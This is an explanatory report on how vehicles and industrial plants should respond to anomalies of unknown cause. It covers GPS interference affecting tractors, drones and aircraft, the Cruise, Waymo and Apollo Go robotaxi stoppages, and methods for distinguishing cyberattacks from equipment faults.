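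The technology news site 404 Media reported that some farmers stopped their tractors at the ends of their fields and waited. A John Deere dealer in Kansas and Nebraska warned customers that accuracy was "extremely compromised". The dealer also expected months of trouble in fields planted during the storm, because the rows would not match the tractors' stored maps.

Forecasters had predicted the storm, so the general cause was known from the start. A farmer who missed the forecast might have suspected a faulty receiver, but stopping would have been sensible either way. A tractor can stop safely within seconds, and a short delay usually does little harm. Farmers who didn't need later machines to follow the same lines could reasonably steer by hand instead. The worst choice was to let the tractor continue on a position that looked plausible, because the damage would stay hidden until someone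 drove a sprayer over the crop.

### Drones that lose their link

Aviation already has a default response for when a drone loses the radio link to its remote pilot, and it is deliberately the same whatever the cause. The link may fail because of a hill, a flat battery, a broken transmitter or jamming. The FAA's glossary for pilots and controllers defines "lost link" as an interruption after which the aircraft performs a "predictable or planned maneuver". Operators of larger drones program this behaviour in advance and associate it with the flight plan. The drone may also transmit the code 7400 to alert controllers that its pilot can no longer control it.

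EU Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires common classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost control link. If that fails, the drone must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people in the air and on the ground. These requirements apply whether the link was jammed or the pilot dropped the controller.

The usual behaviours are to hold, return or land. They work well if the drone still has a good position, but less well if the same event has affected satellite navigation:

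| Behaviour | What it needs | What happens if the position is false |
|---|---|---|
| Hold over a point | A continuous position | The drone drifts while correcting errors that don't exist |
| Return to the launch site | A position for the whole trip | The drone flies to the wrong place |
| Land immediately | Height and clear ground below | The drone still comes down, but perhaps on a road or in water |

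A hovering drone that has lost its position will drift with the wind, even with no false signal. In a light wind of 5 metres per second, it will travel 3 kilometres in ten minutes.

Losing the link and the position together is more likely than it seems because the two failures, like those of the gauges that freeze together, aren't independent. A deep valley can block both signals, one power failure can disable both receivers, and a jammer may cover both frequencies.

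The plan should have the drone return if the position agrees with its other sensors, and land before it can drift far if the position is missing or inconsistent. Landing is a poor choice over a crowd or a motorway, and software can't fix that, so before take-off the operator has to choose a route with acceptable landing places along it. Experimental software has recovered drones from false readings in the laboratory, but few operators can rely on it yet.

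### When a vehicle can carry on without knowing the cause

Airliners also carry inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation to calculate how far the aircraft has moved since its last known position. A manager at Honeywell, which sells such systems, says in Aviation Week's *Spoofing* that they can work well without GPS "for quite extended periods of time". This is true of expensive systems, which typically drift by a mile or two an hour. That error is acceptable over an ocean but far too large for finding a runway in fog.

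Cheap sensors drift much faster. If a sensor has a constant acceleration error $b$, the position error after time $t$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2.$$

With an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, a drone would be 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. It could avoid a short patch of interference this way, but it could not fly home from far away. A tractor that needs to stay within a few centimetres would have to stop within seconds.

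The other source must also be independent of GPS. OpsGroup warns that some aircraft blend GPS into their inertial position, and that an inertial system can pick up a false position during setup on the ground. The navigation computer may also use GPS to choose which ground beacons to tune. Even after GPS is removed from that computer, it still feeds the terrain warning system. IATA advises crews to check their position with air traffic control before they start troubleshooting, which rightly puts the safety of the flight before the diagnosis. But controllers may be looking at positions the aircraft has broadcast from its GPS receiver. Radar avoids this problem because it locates the aircraft without using GPS.

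Bad weather can make a backup inadequate. On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines crew lost GPS near Grozny, in Russia, and fog made it difficult to land using beacons. They turned back after two failed attempts to land, and the aircraft later crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 people. President Putin has said Russian air-defence missiles exploded near the aircraft. Faragher told Hunt that without the GPS interference it would very likely have landed an hour earlier.

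Finnair was more cautious at Tartu, in Estonia, where the ground-based landing aids were inadequate. It suspended its flights there for a month in 2024 while the airport improved the aids.

Crews must also decide when to trust satellite navigation again. IATA found that receivers often need more than 30 minutes to recover. OpsGroup suggests waiting for a period of normal readings, such as ten minutes, before reconnecting GPS to the navigation computer. Even then, a receiver that looks normal may still hold false data, and usually only a full reset on the ground is certain to clear it.

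Mechanics should then check whether the receiver was faulty. On routes where military interference affects nearly every flight, a crew can easily blame it for a receiver fault and hand the aircraft to the next crew unrepaired.

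## Driverless cars that stopped and waited for help, 2023 to 2026

Unlike an airliner, a driverless taxi can usually stop when something goes wrong, and robotaxi companies employ remote staff to help get stopped cars moving again. This arrangement failed in three incidents, each time in a different way. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her while pulling over. During a power cut in the same city in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent more requests than its staff could answer promptly. In Wuhan, China, in March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's cars stopped in traffic on the same evening.

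### What counts as stopping safely

When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it tries to stop in a minimal risk condition. A car parked at the kerb with its hazard lights on has done this well, but it is less clear whether a car stopped in the middle lane of a ring road has done it at all.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes four years of pushing for a "floor" under the term "minimal risk condition" in SAE J3016, so that not every stop would qualify. He bases his argument on the standard's levels of automation, under which a level 4 car must deal with its own failures, while a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over. Smith would class a car as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably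 the right label, because the car depends on someone being free to help it.

Remote assistants only answer a car's questions, such as whether a traffic light is really out, while the car's own software steers and brakes. They don't have to take over a moving vehicle by hand, as the co-pilots of Air France 447 did. A slow answer is therefore harmless if the car is waiting in a parking bay, but not if it is waiting in a junction.

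### Cruise: a safe action that depended on the diagnosis

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but also hit her. It then moved off again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (Gioino, 2026, *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*).

About five weeks later, Cruise explained in a recall notice that its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over, the default response, is sensible after a minor side collision with another car because it clears the lane, but it is about the worst thing a car can do with a person underneath it. The software had only moments to determine which kind of collision had happened.

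It would have been better here for the car to stay still after any contact until a person had looked through the cameras. To follow that rule, a car only has to detect that a collision has happened, not identify its type. The rule has drawbacks, since a car that stays in a fast lane may be hit again, and a remote assistant may not be able to see underneath it. But moving a car with someone beneath it is almost certain to injure them further, while a second crash is only possible.

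### San Francisco: thousands of dark traffic lights

Nearly a third of San Francisco lost power on Saturday 20 December 2025. Traffic lights failed across the city, police directed traffic at some junctions, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home.

Waymo's cars already treated a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and they take turns. This response is cause-independent, because it works whether the light is out from a power cut, a blown fuse or sabotage. The trouble came from an extra step described in Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, in which a car would occasionally ask a remote assistant to confirm its choice before it crossed.

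The company had introduced these confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and found that they worked in smaller outages. On 20 December its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed, which made the jams worse. Smith noticed in photographs that some robotaxis were blocking others.

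Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. On 23 December it published its account and said it was updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so the cars could cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights were out. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and training for police and firefighters.

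Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. That is plausible, because human drivers were stuck too. But Waymo has an interest in that explanation, and its account omits how many requests for help its cars made, how many assistants were on duty and how long the delays lasted. Without those figures, nobody outside Waymo can work out how much of the congestion its cars caused.

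Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had speculated about several possible causes. The power cut might have taken down the mobile networks, so that the cars could not reach anyone. Or the assistants might have replied with suggestions that the cars' software rejected as unsafe. Smith also suggested that companies are bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Waymo's account best fits this last suggestion, because a backlog can form only if the requests arrive, though some cars may still have lost their connection.

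The cause of the dark traffic lights was public knowledge that day, so a quicker diagnosis would have helped the cars but not the city. When a car detects a single dark light, its camera might have failed to see a lit one, so it is reasonable to check. When cars all over the city report dark lights and the power company reports an outage, a camera failure is very unlikely and checking adds little.

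### How the backlog grows

The number of assistants that a fleet needs is

$$\text{staff} = \frac{\text{cars}\times\text{requests per car per hour}\times\text{seconds per answer}}{3600}.$$

The figures in this example are invented, not Waymo's. If 800 cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the requests occupy about 7 people, so a company that employs 20 appears to have plenty to spare.

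If a power cut raises the rate to 12 requests per car per hour, the fleet needs 80 people to answer them. The 20 on duty can answer 2,400 of the 9,600 requests arriving each hour, so the backlog initially grows by 7,200 an hour.

The backlog can't keep growing at that rate if each car stands still until it gets its answer, because a waiting car sends no new requests. The backlog levels off when 600 cars are standing and the 200 still moving send 2,400 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer. Each car then waits 15 minutes for a 30-second reply, drives for about five minutes and stops again. More than 500 cars are already standing still after ten minutes.

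| Change | Cars moving | Cars standing in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 600 |
| 40 staff instead of 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 6 requests an hour instead of 12 | 400 | 400 |
| Both of these | Nearly 800 | Few, if requests arrive evenly |
| Park 600 cars off the road first | Nearly 200 | Few, if requests arrive evenly |

Parking 600 cars, three-quarters of the fleet, would barely reduce the transport it provides, since only 200 cars could have been moving anyway. The parked cars would be at the kerb instead of in the junctions. In practice the company should park a few more than 600, because requests for help come in bunches, and queues will still form if the number of cars in service exactly matches what the staff can handle.

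A real backlog would probably be worse than this one, because the calculation assumes that the request rate stays at 12. A street full of stationary robotaxis is an unusual situation that may prompt more requests. Smith warns that handling the queue poorly can also make delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. For example, answering requests in order of arrival wastes effort if the tenth car in a blocked street gets its answer before the first. The assistants need to free the front car first, so their software has to treat the cars as a group.

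### Wuhan: more than 100 cars halt in one evening

Wuhan was one of the main cities for Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports that its cars were blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more.

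Some of the robotaxis had stopped on elevated roads and ring roads with traffic still moving fast around them. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), passenger Lu Guanggu describes an abrupt stop on a raised section of the Third Ring Road. The doors would open, but he stayed inside because of the passing traffic. His usual 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

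How quickly passengers got help varied widely. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes one who read on the screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, he pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and got out. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger said the system kept cutting off his emergency calls and that he phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. A third got through after half an hour, and the agent told him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a safe place, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026).

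As in San Francisco, a queue formed for help, this time of passengers rather than cars. A help line that can easily handle one stranded passenger may fail when a hundred call at once. Besides an answer, the passengers needed someone to come and move the car.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story from late April, reported that three government agencies had met officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review the robotaxis' safety. China had also stopped issuing new permits, so no company could add cars, start a new trial or enter another city.

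### What officials have said about the cause

Within hours of the stoppage, Wuhan's police attributed it to a suspected "system failure". That preliminary finding was still the only official one in early September 2026. On 2 April the city's transport bureau said that an investigation had begun and that it would publish the conclusions. In July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that the government had not published the details. More than five months after the incident, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause.

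"System failure" describes what happened more than it explains it. A faulty update, a broken data centre, a severed cable or an attack could each cause one. The police did not mention an attack, but their wording does not rule one out.

Commentators have been more specific about the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's central computers than suffered a fault in their driving software. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought either a communication problem or a software flaw might have triggered a "safe stop". By July, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presented the lost connection as the established cause without citing a source.

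The passengers' accounts fit this idea. The agent who answered the emergency call blamed a network fault, and an automated message in Lu's car mentioned a "network issue" after about half an hour. Lu recalled that his car left the main carriageway once the emergency system responded. Its motor, steering and at least some of its sensors must have worked by then, so the car may have been waiting for permission to move.

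Still, customer service agents tend to repeat whatever explanation they have in the first hour, and a car that works at ten o'clock may not have worked at nine. The number of cars shows only that they had something in common, which could be a network connection, the same software or the same map. The record of what the cars' computers detected would probably settle the question, but nobody has published it.

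China lifted its restrictions without publishing why the cars had stopped. According to The Star, the national review ended in late June and permits resumed gradually. Wuhan residents saw Apollo Go cars on the road from early July, some with safety drivers, and by 3 August people could book rides in three districts. FintecDaily describes these as outlying areas with simpler roads, and in one, customers waited a long time without getting a car.

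Restarting before the cause is public can be reasonable. As at the Saudi refinery, the system should be safe under every explanation that investigators have not ruled out. If Baidu has made its cars leave the road by themselves whenever they lose contact, they will cope with a severed cable as well as a failed server. The regulators may know that Baidu has made this change, but passengers have no way to check.

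### Why one car can stop where a hundred cannot

A car that stops in its lane trades one risk for another. Moving to the roadside may cause a crash, particularly if the car's readings are in doubt, but standing still exposes the car to traffic for as long as it waits. If $m$ is the chance that pulling over causes a crash, $h$ the chance of a crash for each minute in the lane, and $T$ the number of minutes until help arrives, pulling over is safer when

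$$m < hT.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pulling over carries a crash risk of 50 in 100,000 and that each minute stopped in the lane adds a risk of 1 in 100,000. The company has ten recovery crews, and each needs half an hour to reach a car and move it. If one car fails, it waits 30 minutes, at a risk of 30 in 100,000. This is lower than the risk of pulling over, so the car should stay where it is.

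If 100 cars fail together, the crews need ten rounds. The last passengers wait five hours and the average wait is 165 minutes, which raises the average risk to about 165 in 100,000, more than three times the risk of pulling over. Each car behaves as the single car did and has no worse a fault, but stopping has become unsafe because the other 99 cars need the same crews.

A safety assessment that tests one car at a time would miss both this and the effect on everyone else. Drivers can get round one stopped car, but when stopped cars block several main roads at once, the detours fill up, and so do the routes that ambulances and recovery crews need.

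Most flat tyres and broken sensors in a fleet are probably independent of one another, but robotaxis rely on shared systems much more than ordinary cars do. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) points out that companies run routing, navigation and remote assistance for a whole fleet through central computers, so one failure there can stop many cars at once. A hard frost can similarly make many water gauges fail together.

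The car can't determine $T$. If it has lost its connection, it can't detect whether other cars are stranded too. It should assume a long wait, because whatever cut it off may have cut off others and because it can't call for help. A lost connection is therefore a reason to get out of the lane, even though a car with a similar problem and a working connection might do better to stay where it is and request help.

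### Pulling over first

Zhu thinks the Wuhan cars should ideally have moved to the roadside instead of stopping in active lanes. China's draft national standard is consistent with this view, since it says a car must be able to use its own systems to handle a lost connection, according to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026).

To do this, a car needs enough map data and computing power on board to find a stopping place without outside help. Elevated roads often have no shoulder, so the car would have to continue slowly to the next exit, which is a fail-degraded response. Some passengers might find being in a slow car on a fast road as frightening as being in a stationary one. If the fault is in the car's own cameras or driving computer, its best option may be to brake in its lane.

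An industry source quoted by FintecDaily defended the Wuhan stop as a deliberate safety strategy. That defence works only if the cars' software could no longer judge what was around them, in which case stopping a hundred cars in their lanes was much safer than letting them drive on. Lu's account suggests that at least one of the cars had not lost that ability, or had soon recovered it.

One rule can cover both cases, even though Cruise's accident seems to be a reason not to pull over. A car should stay still after touching anything until a person has checked around it, but should leave the lane if it has touched nothing and can still see. The software can follow this rule without identifying what caused the anomaly. The rule is a problem for a car that is hit from behind after stopping on a motorway, because it would keep the car there. That car needs a fast human response more than any other,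 so its request should go to the head of the queue.

### Asking less often

Waymo chose to reduce the number of confirmations, which was sensible because a software change can reach every car within hours, while new assistants take much longer to hire and train. But some of the checks may have been useful. If an assistant would have corrected one crossing in 1,000, removing the check at 7,000 dark signals would let about seven mistakes through. Waymo can presumably find the true rate by counting how often its records show an assistant overruling a car. Its account of the outage doesn't include that figure, which would show whether the change was safe.

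Cars could send fewer requests without dropping the check altogether. Once an assistant has confirmed that the lights at a junction are out, the next fifty cars to arrive could rely on that confirmation instead of asking again. This would reduce the load most at the busiest junctions. It would also spread a wrong answer to all fifty cars, so the confirmation should expire after a few minutes in case the power returns.

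A car's request for help could also expire. If no reply came within a minute, the car could treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross, or turn away and find somewhere to wait. Smith could not say what Waymo's cars do while they wait for an assistant, though for a fleet in a blackout their behavior while waiting is as important as what they ask.

The information that Waymo has added about power cuts helps only during power cuts. It won't reduce requests for help if the next spike comes from floods, smoke or a parade.

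### Keeping the number of stopped cars small

A company can also limit how many of its cars could stop at the same time. It can install new software on a few dozen cars before the rest. It can divide the fleet among, say, four separate central computers, so that if one fails, three-quarters of the cars keep working. It can also connect each car through more than one mobile network, and Smith wondered whether Waymo had done this. These measures cost money and protect only against shared weaknesses that someone has thought of. The four central computers may still fail together if they all run the same faulty program.

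The simplest measure is to have fewer cars on the road. Waymo did this in San Francisco after the streets had already jammed, and it suspended its service in central Los Angeles after protesters burned several of its cars in June 2025, Gioino writes. A customer told 王 that Apollo Go had withdrawn its cars from a whole city because of the weather, though the app continued to offer rides. Companies could set a threshold for such decisions. In the invented fleet of 800, the company would start parking cars when the average wait for an answer passed, say, one minute, and continue until the wait fell again.

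Parking the cars before they get stuck also saves the police work. In Wuhan they had to find someone to drive at least one passenger's car away, which would have been impossible without a steering wheel. Smith argues that police and firefighters in cities such as San Francisco are in effect subsidising the industry by doing this work, and wants companies to plan with local officials for times when assistants and recovery crews are overwhelmed.

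But people may need transport most in an emergency, and the more a city depends on robotaxis, the more harm it does to withdraw them. Smith raises this too. A fleet that leaves the streets at the first sign of trouble is no use in an evacuation. While robotaxis are a small part of a city's traffic, that loss is tolerable because clear streets for ambulances are worth more. It would be harder to accept in a district where few people still owned a car.

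Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, adding to the gridlock around the Independence Day celebrations. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for statewide rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, describes a proposal later that month for federal standards that would require robotaxis to keep out of the way of emergency crews. The changes Waymo made in December were mostly about dark traffic lights, so the July jams don't prove that those changes failed. But the July jams are harder to excuse than jams caused by an unexpected power cut, because Waymo knew the date of the holiday and could have decided weeks earlier how many cars to send out.

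## Telling an attack from a fault, and when the answer changes the action

A robotaxi that loses its connection can pull out of traffic without knowing why the connection failed. The technicians who later repair it need to know the cause, because a new modem fixes a hardware fault but won't keep an intruder out. In an industrial plant, the suspected cause often matters much sooner, since it can determine whether production continues.

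Few plants have a dependable way to tell an attack from a fault. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou, 2020) reports interviews with 19 researchers, security experts and engineers at steel and water plants. Eighteen had either adopted no method for making the distinction or not come across even a nearly robust algorithm for it.

Yet their plants respond differently to suspected attacks and suspected faults. A plant may shut down for hours after a suspected attack. It usually keeps running after a suspected fault while maintenance staff investigate, and if the fault is serious, they fit spare parts or switch to backup equipment. Mistaking one for the other can therefore stop a healthy plant or leave a compromised one running.

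Measurements alone may not show whether an anomaly is an attack or a fault. In a water test network, a statistical detector could not distinguish a leak caused by an attack from a similar fault. Ahmed and colleagues suggest looking for other clues, arguing that a fault is usually abrupt and affects one device, while an attacker stays longer and changes several devices at once. They offer these clues as ideas for research, and both have exceptions. A frost can disable several gauges together, and a worn sensor can drift for months.

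### From a noticed anomaly to a decision

Idaho National Laboratory developed its procedure for judging anomalies with US energy companies. It is called CyOTE, short for Cybersecurity for the Operational Technology Environment. Idaho National Laboratory's *Methodology for Cybersecurity in Operational Technology Environments* (2021) describes roughly these steps:

1. Someone notices an anomaly that deserves investigation, which the laboratory calls a triggering event. The first hint may be an alarm, an operator's feeling that something is wrong, or a business record such as a rise in orders for spare parts.
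2. That person alerts the operators, the engineers who maintain the control system and the security staff.
3. Together they establish whether the change was physical, digital or both, and look for its counterpart. If a circuit breaker has opened, for example, there should be a record of a protective relay tripping it or of someone sending an "open" command.
4. They compare the anomaly with a public catalogue of attackers' known techniques.
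5. They look for related anomalies and repeat steps 3 and 4 for each. They also draw a diagram of what they have found, including signs that they expected but that were missing.
6. The company chooses between its incident response, which treats the anomaly as an attack, and ordinary repair.

The last step works like a statistical test. In *HP in Cybersecurity*, Chanoski and Rodriguez (2021) treat an ordinary failure as the starting hypothesis, which the company rejects only if there is enough evidence of an attack. The laboratory advises companies to decide beforehand how much evidence they need, because agreeing on this is harder during an emergency. Three or more techniques that fit together and don't contradict the other findings may be compelling.

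Staff are right to assume an ordinary failure at first, because most anomalies are not attacks. But under the procedure, they go on to repair whenever they find too little evidence of an attack, whether they searched for a week or had no logs to search. They should therefore record how thoroughly they searched and avoid destroying evidence during the repair. At the Saudi refinery, disconnecting the power cleared the memory of the suspect controller.

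CyOTE also isn't meant for real-time decisions. While operators, engineers and security staff compare their records, the plant still needs a default behaviour.

One of the laboratory's examples shows how tempting it is to skip the investigation. In 2021 it presented the disputed Oldsmar incident as an attack and wrote that the plant's managers had immediately concluded the same, because of the event's "obvious malicious nature". But the laboratory also reported that authorised remote users often took control of the screen without telling the operator, which was a reason for doubt. Once the operator had corrected the setting, the diagnosis could have waited for steps 2 to 5.

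The laboratory has since turned the procedure into an application, described in *Operational Process for Trigger Identification and Comprehension (OPTIC)* (Honas, 2024). The application guides staff through the questions and builds a timeline of what they report. This should make it harder to skip a step, though staff still have to judge what the evidence means.

### What people can tell

What staff expect affects how well they can tell an attack from a fault. In September 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held an exercise in which utilities tried to restore power 30 days into a blackout while an attacker worked against them. Idaho National Laboratory reports that one utility's control centre lost contact with a controller in a substation. Restarting the controller didn't help, so the utility sent a technician.

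The utility's staff followed seven lines of inquiry and ruled out 18 attack techniques before they decided that the controller had failed. A representative of the manufacturer then found that the controller's memory was full. A software update had gone wrong months earlier, and one log file had been growing ever since. The staff had concentrated on the communications link instead of the controller, which probably delayed the diagnosis.

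They reached the right answer, but they had learned from the exercise to presume an attack. In contrast, the student pilots whom Durieux and colleagues tested at first seemed to attribute a simulated attack to broken instruments. Each group sensibly started with the explanation that its situation made likely, so a person's first guess adds little to what they already believed.

Researchers have also given operators new evidence to judge. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) had people help detect false satellite positions by working out visually where a drone was. If a drone reports that it is over a bridge and the operator sees only forest, the reported position is wrong.

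People can't do this continuously for several drones, so in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues asked the operator to check only occasionally. They modeled the drone's mission as a game between the operator and an attacker, and ran experiments to learn how people do the task.

This check shows that a position is false, but not why. A defective receiver could also report that the drone is over the bridge. The cause hardly matters for that drone, because it should stop relying on the receiver either way. It matters more for nearby drones, because an attack may affect them too.

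Researchers would have to give operators a mix of hacked and faulty vehicles and count the mistakes to find out whether people can tell them apart. The experiment with pilots could not measure this because every scenario used falsified data. DARPA's exercise included one accidental fault among the attacks, but a single case can't show how often people get it right.

### Turning clues into a probability

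Experts can list ten suspicious signs and still disagree about what the signs indicate together. One way to combine the signs is a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to their possible signs, with a probability attached to each link. When someone enters the signs they have seen, a computer calculates the probability of each cause.

*Development of a Bayesian Network to Model Malicious Cyber-Activity* (Bowman and Maccarone, 2022) describes a Bayesian network for CyOTE. Its four layers, from top to bottom, are the stage an attack has reached, the attacker's immediate aims (such as getting in), the techniques that serve those aims, and the signs that staff can observe. Bowman and Maccarone asked experts how often each sign appears in normal operation and how likely it is when an attacker uses the associated technique.

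Two of their examples show how much signs can differ:

| Sign | Chance of seeing it without the technique | Chance of seeing it with the technique | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: normally appears once a year | 0.2% | 95% | 475 |
| Weak: normally appears every week | 14% | 20% | 1.4 |

The 14% is one day in seven, so the figures seem to be for a single day. Suppose the prior probability that an attacker is using the technique is one in 1,000. By the rule used for the pumps at Maroochy, the strong sign raises this to about one in three, but the weak sign raises it only to one in 700.

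It would take about 17 independent weak signs to match one strong one, but weak signs in a real plant are often related. A day of maintenance can produce unfamiliar logins, restarted devices and missing data together, and if a network counted these as separate evidence, its estimate would be far too confident.

The probabilities also rest on expert opinion. The researchers asked experts to vote on how common each aim is early in an attack, then adjusted the results after checking how the network behaved. The estimate for moving between computers, for example, rose from 30–40% to 50–60%.

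Bowman and Maccarone applied the network to EKANS, a ransomware attack that disrupted three manufacturers, including Honda, in 2020. The estimated likelihood of a damaging attack rose as they added more signs. This is encouraging, but a network that raised its estimate for any sign of trouble would have produced the same result. Running their network on a hundred ordinary breakdowns would show how often it raises a false alarm.

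### A floodgate with a wrong water level

Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2021), a team that includes researchers at Delft University of Technology, built a network for telling an attack from a technical failure. *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* uses the example of a Dutch floodgate whose electronic sensor reports the wrong water level. The error could close the gate unnecessarily and hold up cargo ships, or open it when it should be shut and let in a flood. Replacing the sensor would fix a technical failure but would not keep an attacker out.

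The operator first notices that the sensor disagrees with a physical scale in the water. This simple comparison already rules out one explanation, a real rise in the water that the sensor is reporting correctly. (Weather can still be the reason the sensor failed.)

The network then combines eight factors that describe the sensor's situation before anything went wrong with nine test results that describe what the operator finds afterwards. Five of the factors make an attack more likely, such as easy physical access or a missing software update. The other three make a failure more likely: poor maintenance, no shielding against electrical interference, and an exposed location. The test results include findings such as a worn cable, suspicious network traffic, or a sensor that works again after cleaning.

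Records of past attacks and failures were missing or too sensitive to share, so the researchers relied on experts. Fourteen people suggested the factors and tests, five experts checked the resulting diagram, and ten supplied the probabilities.

Eight yes-or-no factors have $2^8 = 256$ combinations, and nobody can sensibly estimate 256 separate probabilities. The researchers used a formula, known as a DeMorgan model, that needs only nine numbers:

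$$P(\text{attack}) = \Big[1-(1-v_0)\prod_i(1-v_i)\Big]\prod_j(1-d_j)$$

Here $v_i$ is how strongly each attack factor that is present points to an attack, $v_0$ covers influences that nobody listed, and $d_j$ is how strongly each failure factor that is present points back to a failure. With all five attack factors and no failure factors, the model gives a 97% chance of an attack. The published figures imply that poor maintenance multiplies this by about 0.25, missing shielding by 0.39 and an exposed location by 0.25. With all three, the chance is

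$$0.97\times0.25\times0.39\times0.25\approx 0.02.$$

Before the operator runs any tests, the probability that the same wrong reading comes from an attack can therefore be 97% or 2%.

Both extremes seem too confident. Well-maintained sensors in sheltered places still break, and experts in the Dutch water sector told the researchers that there had been few or no attacks on their systems. That is hard to reconcile with 97%. The 2% figure may be too low for a neglected sensor that anybody can reach, because neglect doesn't keep intruders out.

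Chockalingam and colleagues demonstrated the network with two invented scenarios. It gave a technical failure as the more likely cause in the first, where the sensor was hard to reach but poorly maintained, its cable had deteriorated, and cleaning the sensor restored the correct reading. In the second, the sensor was well maintained but easy to reach, and a second sensor also gave wrong readings, so an attack came out as more likely.

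Most engineers would probably have reached the same conclusions without the network. It would be more useful when the clues conflict, for example when a badly worn cable coincides with suspicious traffic, but the two scenarios don't test this. A second wrong sensor is also ambiguous, since two of the A321's sensors froze together over Bilbao without any attacker.

Nobody has tried the network on a working floodgate or a test installation. The researchers acknowledge that they need such a trial to show how much an operator should trust the network. The list of questions may be more useful than the probabilities, because it reminds the operator to check the cable as well as the network traffic.

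### Checking both ends of the connection

A system can compare its own data in several places instead of asking experts. In *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) put one detector beside the controller and another beside the machine it controls.

A drone with a remote controller can use two detectors to tell a fault from an attack. The controller's detector checks whether the drone's reported movement fits the commands the controller sent. The drone's detector checks whether the commands that arrive fit what the controller should have sent, given how the drone is really moving. If a motor weakens, the drone moves wrongly and the first detector raises an alarm. The second does not, because the controller is still responding correctly to what it measures. If someone alters the data passing between the drone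 and the controller, the commands no longer fit the movement, and the second detector raises an alarm.

| Detector at the controller | Detector on the drone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | Nothing wrong |
| Alarm | Quiet | Fault |
| Quiet | Alarm | Attack |
| Alarm | Alarm | Fault and attack |

The researchers tested the method in a simulation of a drone's pitching motion. A fault set off only the first detector, an attack set off only the second, and the two together set off both. But with another kind of attack, only the second detector responded even when there was also a fault, so the method correctly reported an attack but missed the fault.

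The method also depends on knowing the controller's target, so Xue and colleagues limit it to targets that stay fixed or follow a set pattern. That may suit a drone holding its height, but probably not one that a pilot is steering freely. The method also assumes a simple linear system and has no separate category for environmental events. A strong gust moves the drone in a way the commands don't explain, so the first detector might well report it as a fault.

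Ahsan and colleagues, who study networks of solar panels and batteries, add computer logs to the comparison. They look at the same value in three places: the measurement in the field, the network message that carries it, and the log of the program that uses it. They also compare it with past values from normal operation. Software then traces the value through the program's calculations so an analyst can find where something changed.

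If a measurement is unusual but identical in all three places, the equipment probably has a fault. If it changes on the way, someone may have altered the message. If it arrives intact but the program then calculates something unexpected, the program itself may be compromised.

The researchers worked through five cases:

| What had happened | What the records showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | An unusual value, the same in all three places | Fault |
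| False data on the network | 1,156,740 in the field, 1,430,308 in the message and the log | Attack on the network |
| Tampering with the program's reactive power value | Normal measurements, then an unexpected reactive power value in the program | Attack on the program |
| Tampering with a calculation | Somewhat unusual but matching measurements, then an unexpected active power value | Attack on the program |
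| Equipment fault and altered data together | Different values in the field and the message | Attack on the network, with the fault missed |

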